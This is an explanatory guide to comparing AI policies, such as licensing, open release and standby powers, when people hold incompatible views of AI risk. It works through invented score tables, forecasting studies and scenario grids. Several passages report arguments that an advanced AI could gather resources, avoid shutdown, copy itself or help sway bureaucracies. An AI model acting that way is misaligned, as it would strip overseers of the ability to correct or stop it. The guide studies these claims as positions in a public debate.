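# How to Compare AI Policies When People Hold Incompatible Views of AI Risk

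## Why disagreement about AI risk makes policies hard to compare

Policies for artificial intelligence (AI) range from rules about what companies must publish to outright bans on building certain systems. They are hard to compare because, unlike analysts of a bridge, who usually agree on what will be built and argue about its cost, analysts of AI policy disagree about what AI will become. That disagreement often determines whether a measure looks helpful or harmful. Decision theorists, planners and political philosophers have methods for choosing in such conditions, though they developed most of them for other subjects.

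In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, to restrict who may build the most powerful AI systems. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, a theoretical system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. Companies would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In November, Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reported that the bill was gaining ground after the congressional elections but that moderate Democrats might not support it.

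*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licensing. Ordinary law handles dangerous industries largely by making them pay for harm after it happens, through insurance, bonds and compensation funds. Nobody can compensate for a catastrophe that befalls humanity, so on this argument only preventive measures work, namely licences, independent tests and a legal power to halt.

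The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the same kind of measure as a danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic interventions based on the premise that superintelligent AI will be hard to control will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, contrasts nonproliferation (limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI) with resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover). They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences out.

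A reader could accept much of both arguments, since one is about what to do if AI can cause irreparable harm and the other is about what goes wrong if governments wrongly assume that it can. The chokepoint argument applies a little more broadly because a barrier can fail whatever AI becomes, but how much a failure matters still depends on what gets past it. The disagreement over licensing is therefore mostly about the technology, and more detail about the licensing scheme will not resolve it.

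### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer of ten thousand houses, for example, knows roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. The arrival of a new kind of AI is plainly such a case. According to Knight, people facing uncertainty still turn their opinions into odds, such as "a successes in b trials", and act on them. But they have no set of comparable cases for checking one person's odds against another's.

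Knight's distinction is about missing probabilities. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, later took in more of the trouble. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the conceptual model, that is, how the main forces shaping the future act on one another;
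2. the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in that model;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Because of the words "cannot agree on", a group of people who contradict each other counts as deeply uncertain, even if each of them is confident.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) is among the works that apply the term "deep uncertainty" to AI. It argues that regulators face both deep uncertainty and a lasting shortage of information, and therefore need to be able to act early and adjust quickly. AI policy meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty, though any one would be enough.

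Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about what limits the speed of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to arrive over decades, as institutions adapt. The forecasters' reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. It predicts a profound jump in capabilities, following from developments that it places 2 to 10 years away. If adoption is the bottleneck, requiring a licence to train models restricts something that would not have changed the world quickly anyway, and it may keep useful tools from people who need them. The same requirement acts at the most important stage if the bottleneck is developing the capabilities in the first place.

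Probability estimates do not resolve the disagreement either. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group differed 250-fold on the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the difficulty is that a probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Counting only the star that has been seen, the chance of rolling a star is one in six. Extrapolating from the visible faces gives one in three. If all three hidden faces have stars, the chance could be as high as four in six. The roll is random, but these estimates differ because half the die is hidden.

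Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance dominates in AI risk, so two experts who give the same probability of catastrophe may still disagree. One may say 0.25 believing that the evidence is complete and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Another may say 0.25 based on very little evidence, split in the same proportion, and regard almost the whole question as unknown. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

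People also differ in their values. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) observes that economic officials tend to look at productivity and competitiveness, national security officials at strategic stability and military advantage, and civil society groups at accountability, labour and civil rights. People from two of these groups could have identical forecasts and still rank policies in opposite orders.

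### Where expected-value analysis stalls

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to work out expected value. The analyst lists what each policy would lead to in each possible future, puts a value on each result, multiplies each value by the probability of that future, and adds up:

expected value = (probability of future 1 × value in future 1) + (probability of future 2 × value in future 2) + …

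Formal decision analysis adds up the value of each policy's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the policy with the highest total. Lempert and colleagues call this approach "predict-then-act" and write that, where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision. But it needs one model of what each policy leads to, one set of probabilities and one scale of value, and none of these is available under deep uncertainty.

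Climate change is one example. Economists built models joining the economy to the climate, asked leading experts to assign probabilities to the key quantities, and averaged over the results. The work taught them useful things about early versus delayed action and about sharing the burden among countries, but it was much less effective at producing agreement. As Lempert and colleagues point out, the parties to such a debate know which assumptions favour which policies, and can be expected to pick the probabilities that make the analysis support the policies they already want.

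One person is free to form subjective probabilities, even without evidence, and use them to compare policies by expected value. But the members of a legislature may disagree about the probabilities, and the expected value formula doesn't specify whose to use.

### Three views of what AI is

To compare AI policies when people disagree about risk, we first need to describe the disagreement. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, provides a convenient description. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the work and co-hosted the preparatory meetings. The report sorts the debate into three camps, each with its own worldview, meaning a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop, what harms will follow, what matters and what counts as evidence.

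On the **mirage** view, AI is overhyped. The actors who matter are humans who greatly overestimate a limited technology, including investors, salesmen, officials and users. People who hold this view compare AI with cryptocurrency, or with earlier AI "winters", when funding dried up after grand promises failed. They grant that particular tools are useful. But they worry that a bubble will waste capital, that systems will be put to work before they are ready, and that governments preoccupied with imagined futures will neglect fraud and bad procurement.

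The **normal technology** view holds that AI is powerful in the way steam and electricity were. Electricity raised productivity only after manufacturers reorganised their factories around it, and on this view AI would also need decades of adjustment. The actor is usually a person or organisation using AI, and the dangers are familiar. A system may do well in a pilot but fail in real use, its users may trust it too much, or some countries may adopt it far faster than others. AI may also let attackers do things they previously lacked the skill to do.

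People who hold the **autonomous power** view think that the AI system may itself become an actor. They expect AI to far exceed human abilities, possibly within years, and doubt that even well-meaning builders could keep such systems under control. They base this partly on the pace of progress, especially in software engineering, and partly on the more theoretical argument that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. They draw analogies from biological evolution and pandemics. Some of them rank this risk above the others even if the chance of extinction is low, which is a judgement about value as well as fact.

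The camps are simplifications, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that many people straddle them. The sorting also reflects a particular standpoint. The report examines global risks mainly through the normal technology and autonomous power lenses and gives the mirage view a smaller part. Its sources for the autonomous power camp include a statement on superintelligence by the report's own funder, though it states that its conclusions are those of its authors. The division works well enough for laying out the columns of a comparison, and the report adds five questions for drawing out the assumptions behind a proposal.

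### The score table

A score table puts policies in rows and worldviews in columns. Each cell records how good the policy would be if that worldview were right. The five policies here are deliberately crude, though four resemble proposals in current debate.

*Transparency rules* require developers to disclose their models' capabilities and their own use of those models. The Federation of American Scientists lists greater transparency among the measures that several camps could support for different reasons. *Licensing powerful models* resembles the authorisation scheme in the Sanders and Casar bill, but without the permanent ban.

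*Support for open release* encourages companies to publish model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more guarded version, in which laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models had passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security.

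*Standby powers* combine monitoring with a legal power to restrict AI that can be used only after a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance, is reached. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic has an explicit threshold. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a federal judge could suspend a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

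The scores below are invented so that different methods can be applied to the same case. Each score is the net benefit compared with adopting no new policy, so the top row is all zeros.

| Policy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency rules | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Licensing of powerful models | −20 | −40 | 100 |
| Support for open release | 10 | 40 | −60 |
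| Standby powers | −5 | 15 | 50 |

The −40 for licensing means that if AI is a normal technology, licensing leaves the world 40 points worse off than doing nothing, perhaps because it slows useful adoption and shuts out smaller firms. It does not reflect how probable the normal technology view is. The 100 beside it is the value of the same law in a world where it averts a loss of control. The table also relies on the assumption that a point is worth the same in every column, which a critic could well dispute.

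Even people who agree on every score can disagree about which policy has the higher expected value, because they give the worldviews different weights (shares of credence). Suppose one official gives the three worldviews weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, in the order of the columns. Licensing then has an expected value of −6 − 24 + 10 = −20, and open release has 3 + 24 − 6 = 21. A colleague with weights of 20%, 30% and 50% gets 34 for licensing and −16 for open release. Each therefore expects the other's preferred policy to do more harm than good.

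Three quantities can be read off the table without any weights.

A policy's **regret** under a worldview is the gap between its score and the best score any listed policy gets under that worldview. If AI is a normal technology, open release scores best, at 40. Licensing scores −40, so its regret is 40 − (−40) = 80. Regret depends on which policies are listed. Adding one that beats the current best score under a worldview raises the regret of all the others under that worldview, even though their own scores stay the same.

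**Consensus** is how widely a policy is acceptable across the worldviews considered. A simple measure is the share of worldviews under which the policy does at least as well as no new policy. Standby powers pass under normal technology (15) and autonomous power (50) but fail under mirage (−5), so their consensus is 2/3. The cut-off at zero is a choice, and if people in the mirage camp would accept a loss of 5 to avoid conflict, the consensus would be 3/3. The measure also ignores the size of a failure, and doing nothing scores 3/3 even though its regret under autonomous power is 100.

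**Fidelity** measures how fully a policy delivers what a worldview recommends. It is the policy's score divided by the best score available under that worldview. Under autonomous power, standby powers score 50 against a best of 100, so their fidelity is 0.5. The ratio makes sense only where the best score is above zero, as it is in all three columns, and it is negative when a policy does harm. Policies with the same fidelity can have different regret. Transparency rules also have a fidelity of 0.5 under the mirage view, where they score 5 out of a possible 10, but their regret is 5 points, compared with 50 for standby powers under autonomous power.

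## Describing a worldview so that its holders recognise it

Each column in the score table stands for a set of beliefs, and a label such as "autonomous power" leaves most of them out. One analyst might score licensing at 100 under that label because she assumes a licensing office could recognise an unsafe model, while another who doubts this might give it 20. Somebody therefore has to write down what the worldview contains before anyone scores policies under it. The description needs enough detail that different people would score policies similarly from it, and the people who hold the view have to accept it as theirs.

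### Four parts of a worldview

A description of a worldview needs a causal model (what leads to what), probabilities, values, and standards of evidence, meaning what the holders would accept as a reason to change their minds. Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty covers the first three. The description should list standards of evidence separately because they determine how the holders revise their other beliefs when something new happens.

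In a guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give a longer list of the parts of a worldview: assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for gaining knowledge, predictions and possibly values. They think these parts are closely linked and reinforce one another. They and the AI Futures Project argued at length in print in 2025, so readers can compare the two worldviews part by part.

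Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain from a better AI model to a changed society. Developers turn the model into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws then change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The AI Futures Project describes a shorter chain, in which AI companies use their own systems to do AI research, which produces systems that are better at research. Slow adoption by hospitals hardly affects this chain, because it depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military.

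Only the AI Futures Project gives a date range, the 2 to 10 years mentioned earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. The AI Futures Project tried to get a timeline from them and failed. It then offered 50 to 100 years as an explicit guess, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. An analyst describing the normal technology view should record that Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number, because supplying one would change the view.

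The two teams differ less in their values. The AI Futures Project stresses parents' duty to leave their children a world prepared for the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many people accept both and disagree only about which should take priority when they conflict.

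They differ much more in their standards of evidence. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that the technology is bypassing cautious institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, and note that it counts transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Because one team counts users while the other looks at what they use AI for, a new adoption figure could easily make both more confident in their existing views.

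They also disagree about what to do before the evidence is conclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is actually zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements settled the matter. They also consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, speculative. The AI Futures Project replies that the same reasoning applies to nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative, because forecasters disagree about that too and unknown facts could settle it. It also cites early 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases and others thought that predicting a pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The COVID-19 example favours extrapolation, which the AI Futures Project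 partly acknowledges by also mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces some of these differences to beliefs about intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, with no common scale. When larger models improve steadily across many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence and a pluralist sees systems getting better at those tests. When a model fails, the realist tends to expect an engineering fix, while the pluralist tends to see a basic mismatch. A good description of a worldview therefore includes a few possible results and how someone who holds that view would interpret each.

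A description of a worldview should also define its terms. The Federation of American Scientists points out that "safety" can mean preventing accidents, defending against human attackers, or controlling a system that has itself become a threat. Two people can agree that a policy should put safety first and mean different things by it.

### Whether automated research removes the bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who barely discuss it. In the guide in AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they don't expect this process to produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them.

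Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, such as in drug trials and economic policy.

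The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It attributes the long loop to the amount of data current AI needs, which it says automated research could reduce. On obstacles outside the laboratory, it argues that AI companies face little regulation in adopting their own systems, and that a superintelligent system could help them influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

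The example of the teenager shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years. But it is little evidence about drug trials, where much of the wait is for the drug to act on the body, so a more efficient learner would still have to wait. Whether AI can speed up AI research is a separate question from whether the resulting systems can get past obstacles elsewhere, and someone could answer yes to one and no to the other. Evidence from inside AI companies is mostly about the speed of research, while evidence about the obstacles has to come from places like clinics, courts and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

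### Bringing opponents together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from spring 2023 in which informed people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed so much about AI risk. There were 22 participants, half sceptical and half concerned. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with very good records of prediction, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community.

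The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024), writing in Vox, gives the definition as either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years or more, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion.

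Over eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them narrowed from 250-fold, the same as the one Lohn cites, to about 170-fold. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The project estimated that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux. The concerned group's best cruxes were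 mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

The Forecasting Research Institute found more agreement when it asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The median probability of severe harm within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

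The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups differed largely in their standards of evidence and in which past cases they considered comparable, so it makes sense that near-term facts explained so little of their disagreement. The sample was small, and the estimates date from spring 2023.

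Limited convergence is common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them could at least run a study together and learn when each side's intuition held, which isn't possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

### Finding the premise where two arguments part

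Researchers can also compare people's reasoning without bringing them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. The models identified 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them, including unstated ones that the argument needed. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations.

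The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find claims that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. Since people state some types of premise more often than others, the researchers compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises. A type with a larger share of the root disagreements than of the premises causes more conflict than its frequency alone would explain.

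| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

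Values and definitions were more prominent in arguments about AI companionship, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about whether relief from loneliness is the same good when it comes from an artificial partner.

Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is reassuring about the extraction. But the sample consists of people one podcast host chose to interview, and the method measures the reasoning they expressed in public. People also often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's project also found little moral conflict.

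A bigger limitation for anyone writing descriptions is that none of the five types covers standards of evidence. If one person distrusts long theoretical arguments and another accepts them, the method would probably classify their disagreement as one about causes or forecasts, even though more research on the causal question might not resolve it.

### Ways to build a description

The simplest approach is to ask people to state their own view. Narayanan and Kapoor stated theirs in their guide after seeing how others had read them. Some readers had become more sympathetic to their thesis when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because their thesis allows for continued rapid progress in AI capabilities. An outsider describing their view could easily have made the same mistake. But authors speak only for themselves, and others in their camp may not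 accept every part of what they write.

Interviews and surveys reach more people. An interviewer can ask about assumptions that people find too obvious to mention. This matters because Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of conclusions. The interviewer can also draw the answers as a cognitive map, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and ask the person to correct it. Surveys cover larger groups at lower cost, but respondents can answer only the questions that the researchers thought to ask.

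Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson devised in the 1930s, combines features of both. Researchers collect statements from a debate, usually a few dozen, and ask each participant to arrange them on a fixed grid from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Because the grid has only a few places at each end, participants have to decide what matters most to them. Here is an invented example with five statements and three participants.

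| Statement | Economist | Hospital manager | AI researcher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adoption, more than invention, sets the pace of change | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Earlier technologies are a good guide to AI | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| AI will mostly benefit large firms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People could lose control of AI within ten years | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Waiting for direct evidence of catastrophe is too risky | −2 | −2 | 1 |

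Q methodology groups people whose sorts are similar, whereas an ordinary survey analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways. Everyone here uses the same five scores, which add up to zero and whose squares add up to 10, so the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. The economist and the manager nearly agree, with a correlation of (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 10 = 0.9. The economist's and the researcher's sorts are almost opposite, with a correlation of (−4 − 1 + 0 − 2 − 2) / 10 = −0.9.

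With more participants, researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds a few shared patterns behind many correlations. They construct a typical sort for each pattern and interview people about why they placed statements at the extremes. Researchers don't have to assign people to camps in advance, because they identify the camps from the sorts. The method does not show how common each view is, since the participants are few and not a random sample. It also cannot find a view that participants have no way to express with the given statements.

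### Could an opponent have written it?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to explain an opposing view so well that its supporters think the writer is one of them. To test a description of the autonomous power view, an analyst could collect one-page accounts of it from people who hold it and people who reject it, and pair each insider's page with an outsider's. Other holders of the view would then guess which page in each pair came from the insider. With 20 pairs, a judge guessing at random gets about 10 right, and gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The analyst should ask any judge who does that well what difference they noticed, since it may only be one of style.

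The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. One commenter on the summary disagreed on one point. The concerned group's own account began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction and that some of them seem unlikely, but the sceptics' version left this out.

That omission matters because the sceptics thought catastrophe required many steps, each of them doubtful, while the concerned group thought the same of survival. Someone scoring policies from the sceptics' summary might conclude that blocking any one step would prevent disaster, which the concerned group did not believe.

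### Is there a middle ground?

Many people have looked for a position between *AI 2027* and the normal technology view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think one is surprisingly hard to find. They regard both as coherent worldviews with very different accounts of how technology affects society, so someone who combines parts of each risks contradicting themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

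Narayanan and Kapoor also think each view is hard to understand from inside the other. The *AI 2027* team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and treats their lack of a scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human choices to shape the outcome, so they reply that such scenarios are only meaningful to someone who already accepts the other worldview.

A similar misunderstanding arose over forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at predicting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had never claimed that biology sets the limit. In their view, human ability includes the tools people use, including AI, and no forecaster can remove all the uncertainty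 from an election.

Alexander's objection comes from the earlier AI Futures Project article that the guide responds to. In that article, the AI Futures Project agrees that the biggest disagreement is "paradigmatic", meaning it concerns the basic framework. Its tone is more hopeful about the practical side, and it describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a joint statement on areas of agreement.

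In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic argument, that adoption will be slow, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without first giving it human values. They consider it coherent to accept one and reject or doubt the other, because the two barely overlap. This allows at least one consistent intermediate position, in which AI spreads slowly through the economy but advanced systems are still hard to control. An analyst should give this position its own column, description and scores. Averaging the normal technology and autonomous power columns wouldn't produce it, because the averages would not follow from any account of how AI works.

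### Questioning a proposal

Policy proposals seldom come with a description of the worldview behind them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests five questions to bring it out. Applied to licensing powerful models, they might produce these answers:

1. **Who or what is the relevant actor?** The options are humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves. A licence to train a model makes most sense if the model could be dangerous before anyone misuses it.
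2. **What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on?** The case in Common Dreams relies on a contrast with industries that can pay for the harm they cause.
3. **What risk or opportunity is it mainly about?** Irreversible catastrophe. Fraud and bad procurement would need other measures.
4. **What evidence would support or challenge it?** One candidate is the crux about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.
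5. **Will that evidence arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and can anyone speed it up?** The crux is due to resolve by 2030. The AI Futures Project's 2 to 10 years, counted from 2025, run from 2027 to 2035, so on its view the answer could come too late.

The fifth question is probably the most useful, because supporters and opponents of early action often agree about what would be alarming but disagree about whether there will be time to respond. None of the five covers how likely the risk is, or how much weight each group's interests should get. Chatham House, a British policy institute, fills part of this gap by recommending that everyone label assumptions as assumptions, ask whose interests those assumptions serve, and consider whether they represent everyone affected.

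### Who draws up the list

Even a careful description can hide disagreement within a camp. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that members within each of its groups disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were. An analyst can check for this by having several holders of a view score the same policies separately. If their scores for licensing range from 10 to 100, that view's column should show the range or be split in two.

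A list of worldviews can also omit some. The institute's sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100, which people in a mirage camp, who think AI is mostly hype, would hardly say. The project therefore compared two groups that both expected very powerful AI. Koçak and colleagues mention critics who consider existential risk a distraction from more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Those critics don't fit neatly into the mirage or normal technology columns, since they may believe that AI is already powerful enough to do serious damage.

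Funders and researchers influence these choices, usually without intending to mislead. Open Philanthropy's staff helped pick the concerned experts for a study it paid for. Koçak and colleagues used their own judgement to match the two sides' arguments.

The number of columns also affects the results, even when nobody changes their mind. Standby powers had a consensus of 2/3 in the original table. If the analyst splits autonomous power into a fast version and a slow version, and standby powers help in both, the score rises to 3/4. If the analyst instead splits the mirage view, and standby powers are slightly harmful in both halves, the score falls to 2/4. Regret is less affected, because copying a column doesn't change a policy's regret under each worldview.

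## Scoring each policy under each worldview

Once a worldview's holders accept a description of it, an analyst can fill in its column of the score table. She assumes the description is true, works out what each policy would cause, and scores the results against adopting no new policy. She then moves on to the next worldview.

Licensing, for example, scores −40 in the normal technology column because it would slow adoption and leave fewer small firms while preventing little harm in that world. The analyst should not make the score less negative because she privately expects superintelligence. Her doubt about the normal technology view belongs in the weights, and including it in the score as well would count it twice.

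### Utopias and dystopias

A Dutch team used this procedure in the 1990s to study global environmental change. Its computer model, TARGETS (the Tool to Assess Regional and Global Environmental and Health Targets for Sustainability), linked population, energy, water, food and climate up to 2100. *Perspectives on Global Change* (1997), edited by Jan Rotmans and Bert de Vries, is the main account of the model. Marjolein van Asselt worked with Rotmans on how to handle uncertainty. The team changed many uncertain numbers together, whereas modellers often vary one at a time around a best guess. It did this because a person's guesses about different parts of the world tend to come from the same outlook.

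The team took three outlooks from cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and others developed to explain why social groups fear different risks. Hierarchists think nature can withstand pressure up to a limit, and want experts and governments to find and enforce that limit. Egalitarians think nature is fragile and want to prevent damage, partly by consuming less. Individualists think nature is robust and people are inventive, so they rely on markets and adapt to problems as they arise.

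For each outlook, the team specified how the world works and what policy people with that outlook would adopt. Running each of the three policies in each of the three worlds gives nine combinations. A combination is a **utopia** if the world works as the people making policy believe it does, and a **dystopia** if it works as one of the other outlooks describes. For instance, an individualist policy in an egalitarian's world allows high emissions when the climate reacts strongly to them, while an egalitarian policy in an individualist's world gives up economic growth to avoid damage that would have been mild.

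The invented scores can go into the same kind of grid. Each camp adopts the policy with the highest score in its own column:

| Who chooses, and what | Mirage is right | Normal technology is right | Autonomous power is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mirage camp: open release | 10 | 40 | −60 |
| Normal technology camp: open release | 10 | 40 | −60 |
| Autonomous power camp: licensing | −20 | −40 | 100 |

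The three utopias, on the diagonal, score 10, 40 and 100. Four of the six dystopias do harm. The other two are those where either the mirage or the normal technology camp sets policy and the other is right. They do no harm, because both camps want the same policy.

A grid like this shows how bad the results would be if a camp got its favourite policy and its view was wrong. But it leaves out policies that are no camp's favourite, such as standby powers, which do reasonably well in two of the three worlds. A full table includes them because it scores every policy under each worldview.

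### Eight worlds for American strategy

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) made a larger grid in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Foreign Affairs about American strategy towards China. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions, each with two answers:

1. Will progress in AI lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long period, leaving systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others?
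2. Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, for instance by theft or by training a cheaper model to imitate a better one, or will catching up be slow and costly?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or is it concentrating on using existing technology and copying later?

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. In their advice for each one, Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China, only where China is racing. These are the four worlds concerned, with their original numbers:

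| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | Spending on the most advanced AI | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Within reach | Hard | Perhaps a national mobilisation like the Manhattan Project | As tight as the government can enforce |
| Three | Within reach | Easy | High, with new defences to match each advance | Useless if China can make its own computing hardware, otherwise a way to buy time |
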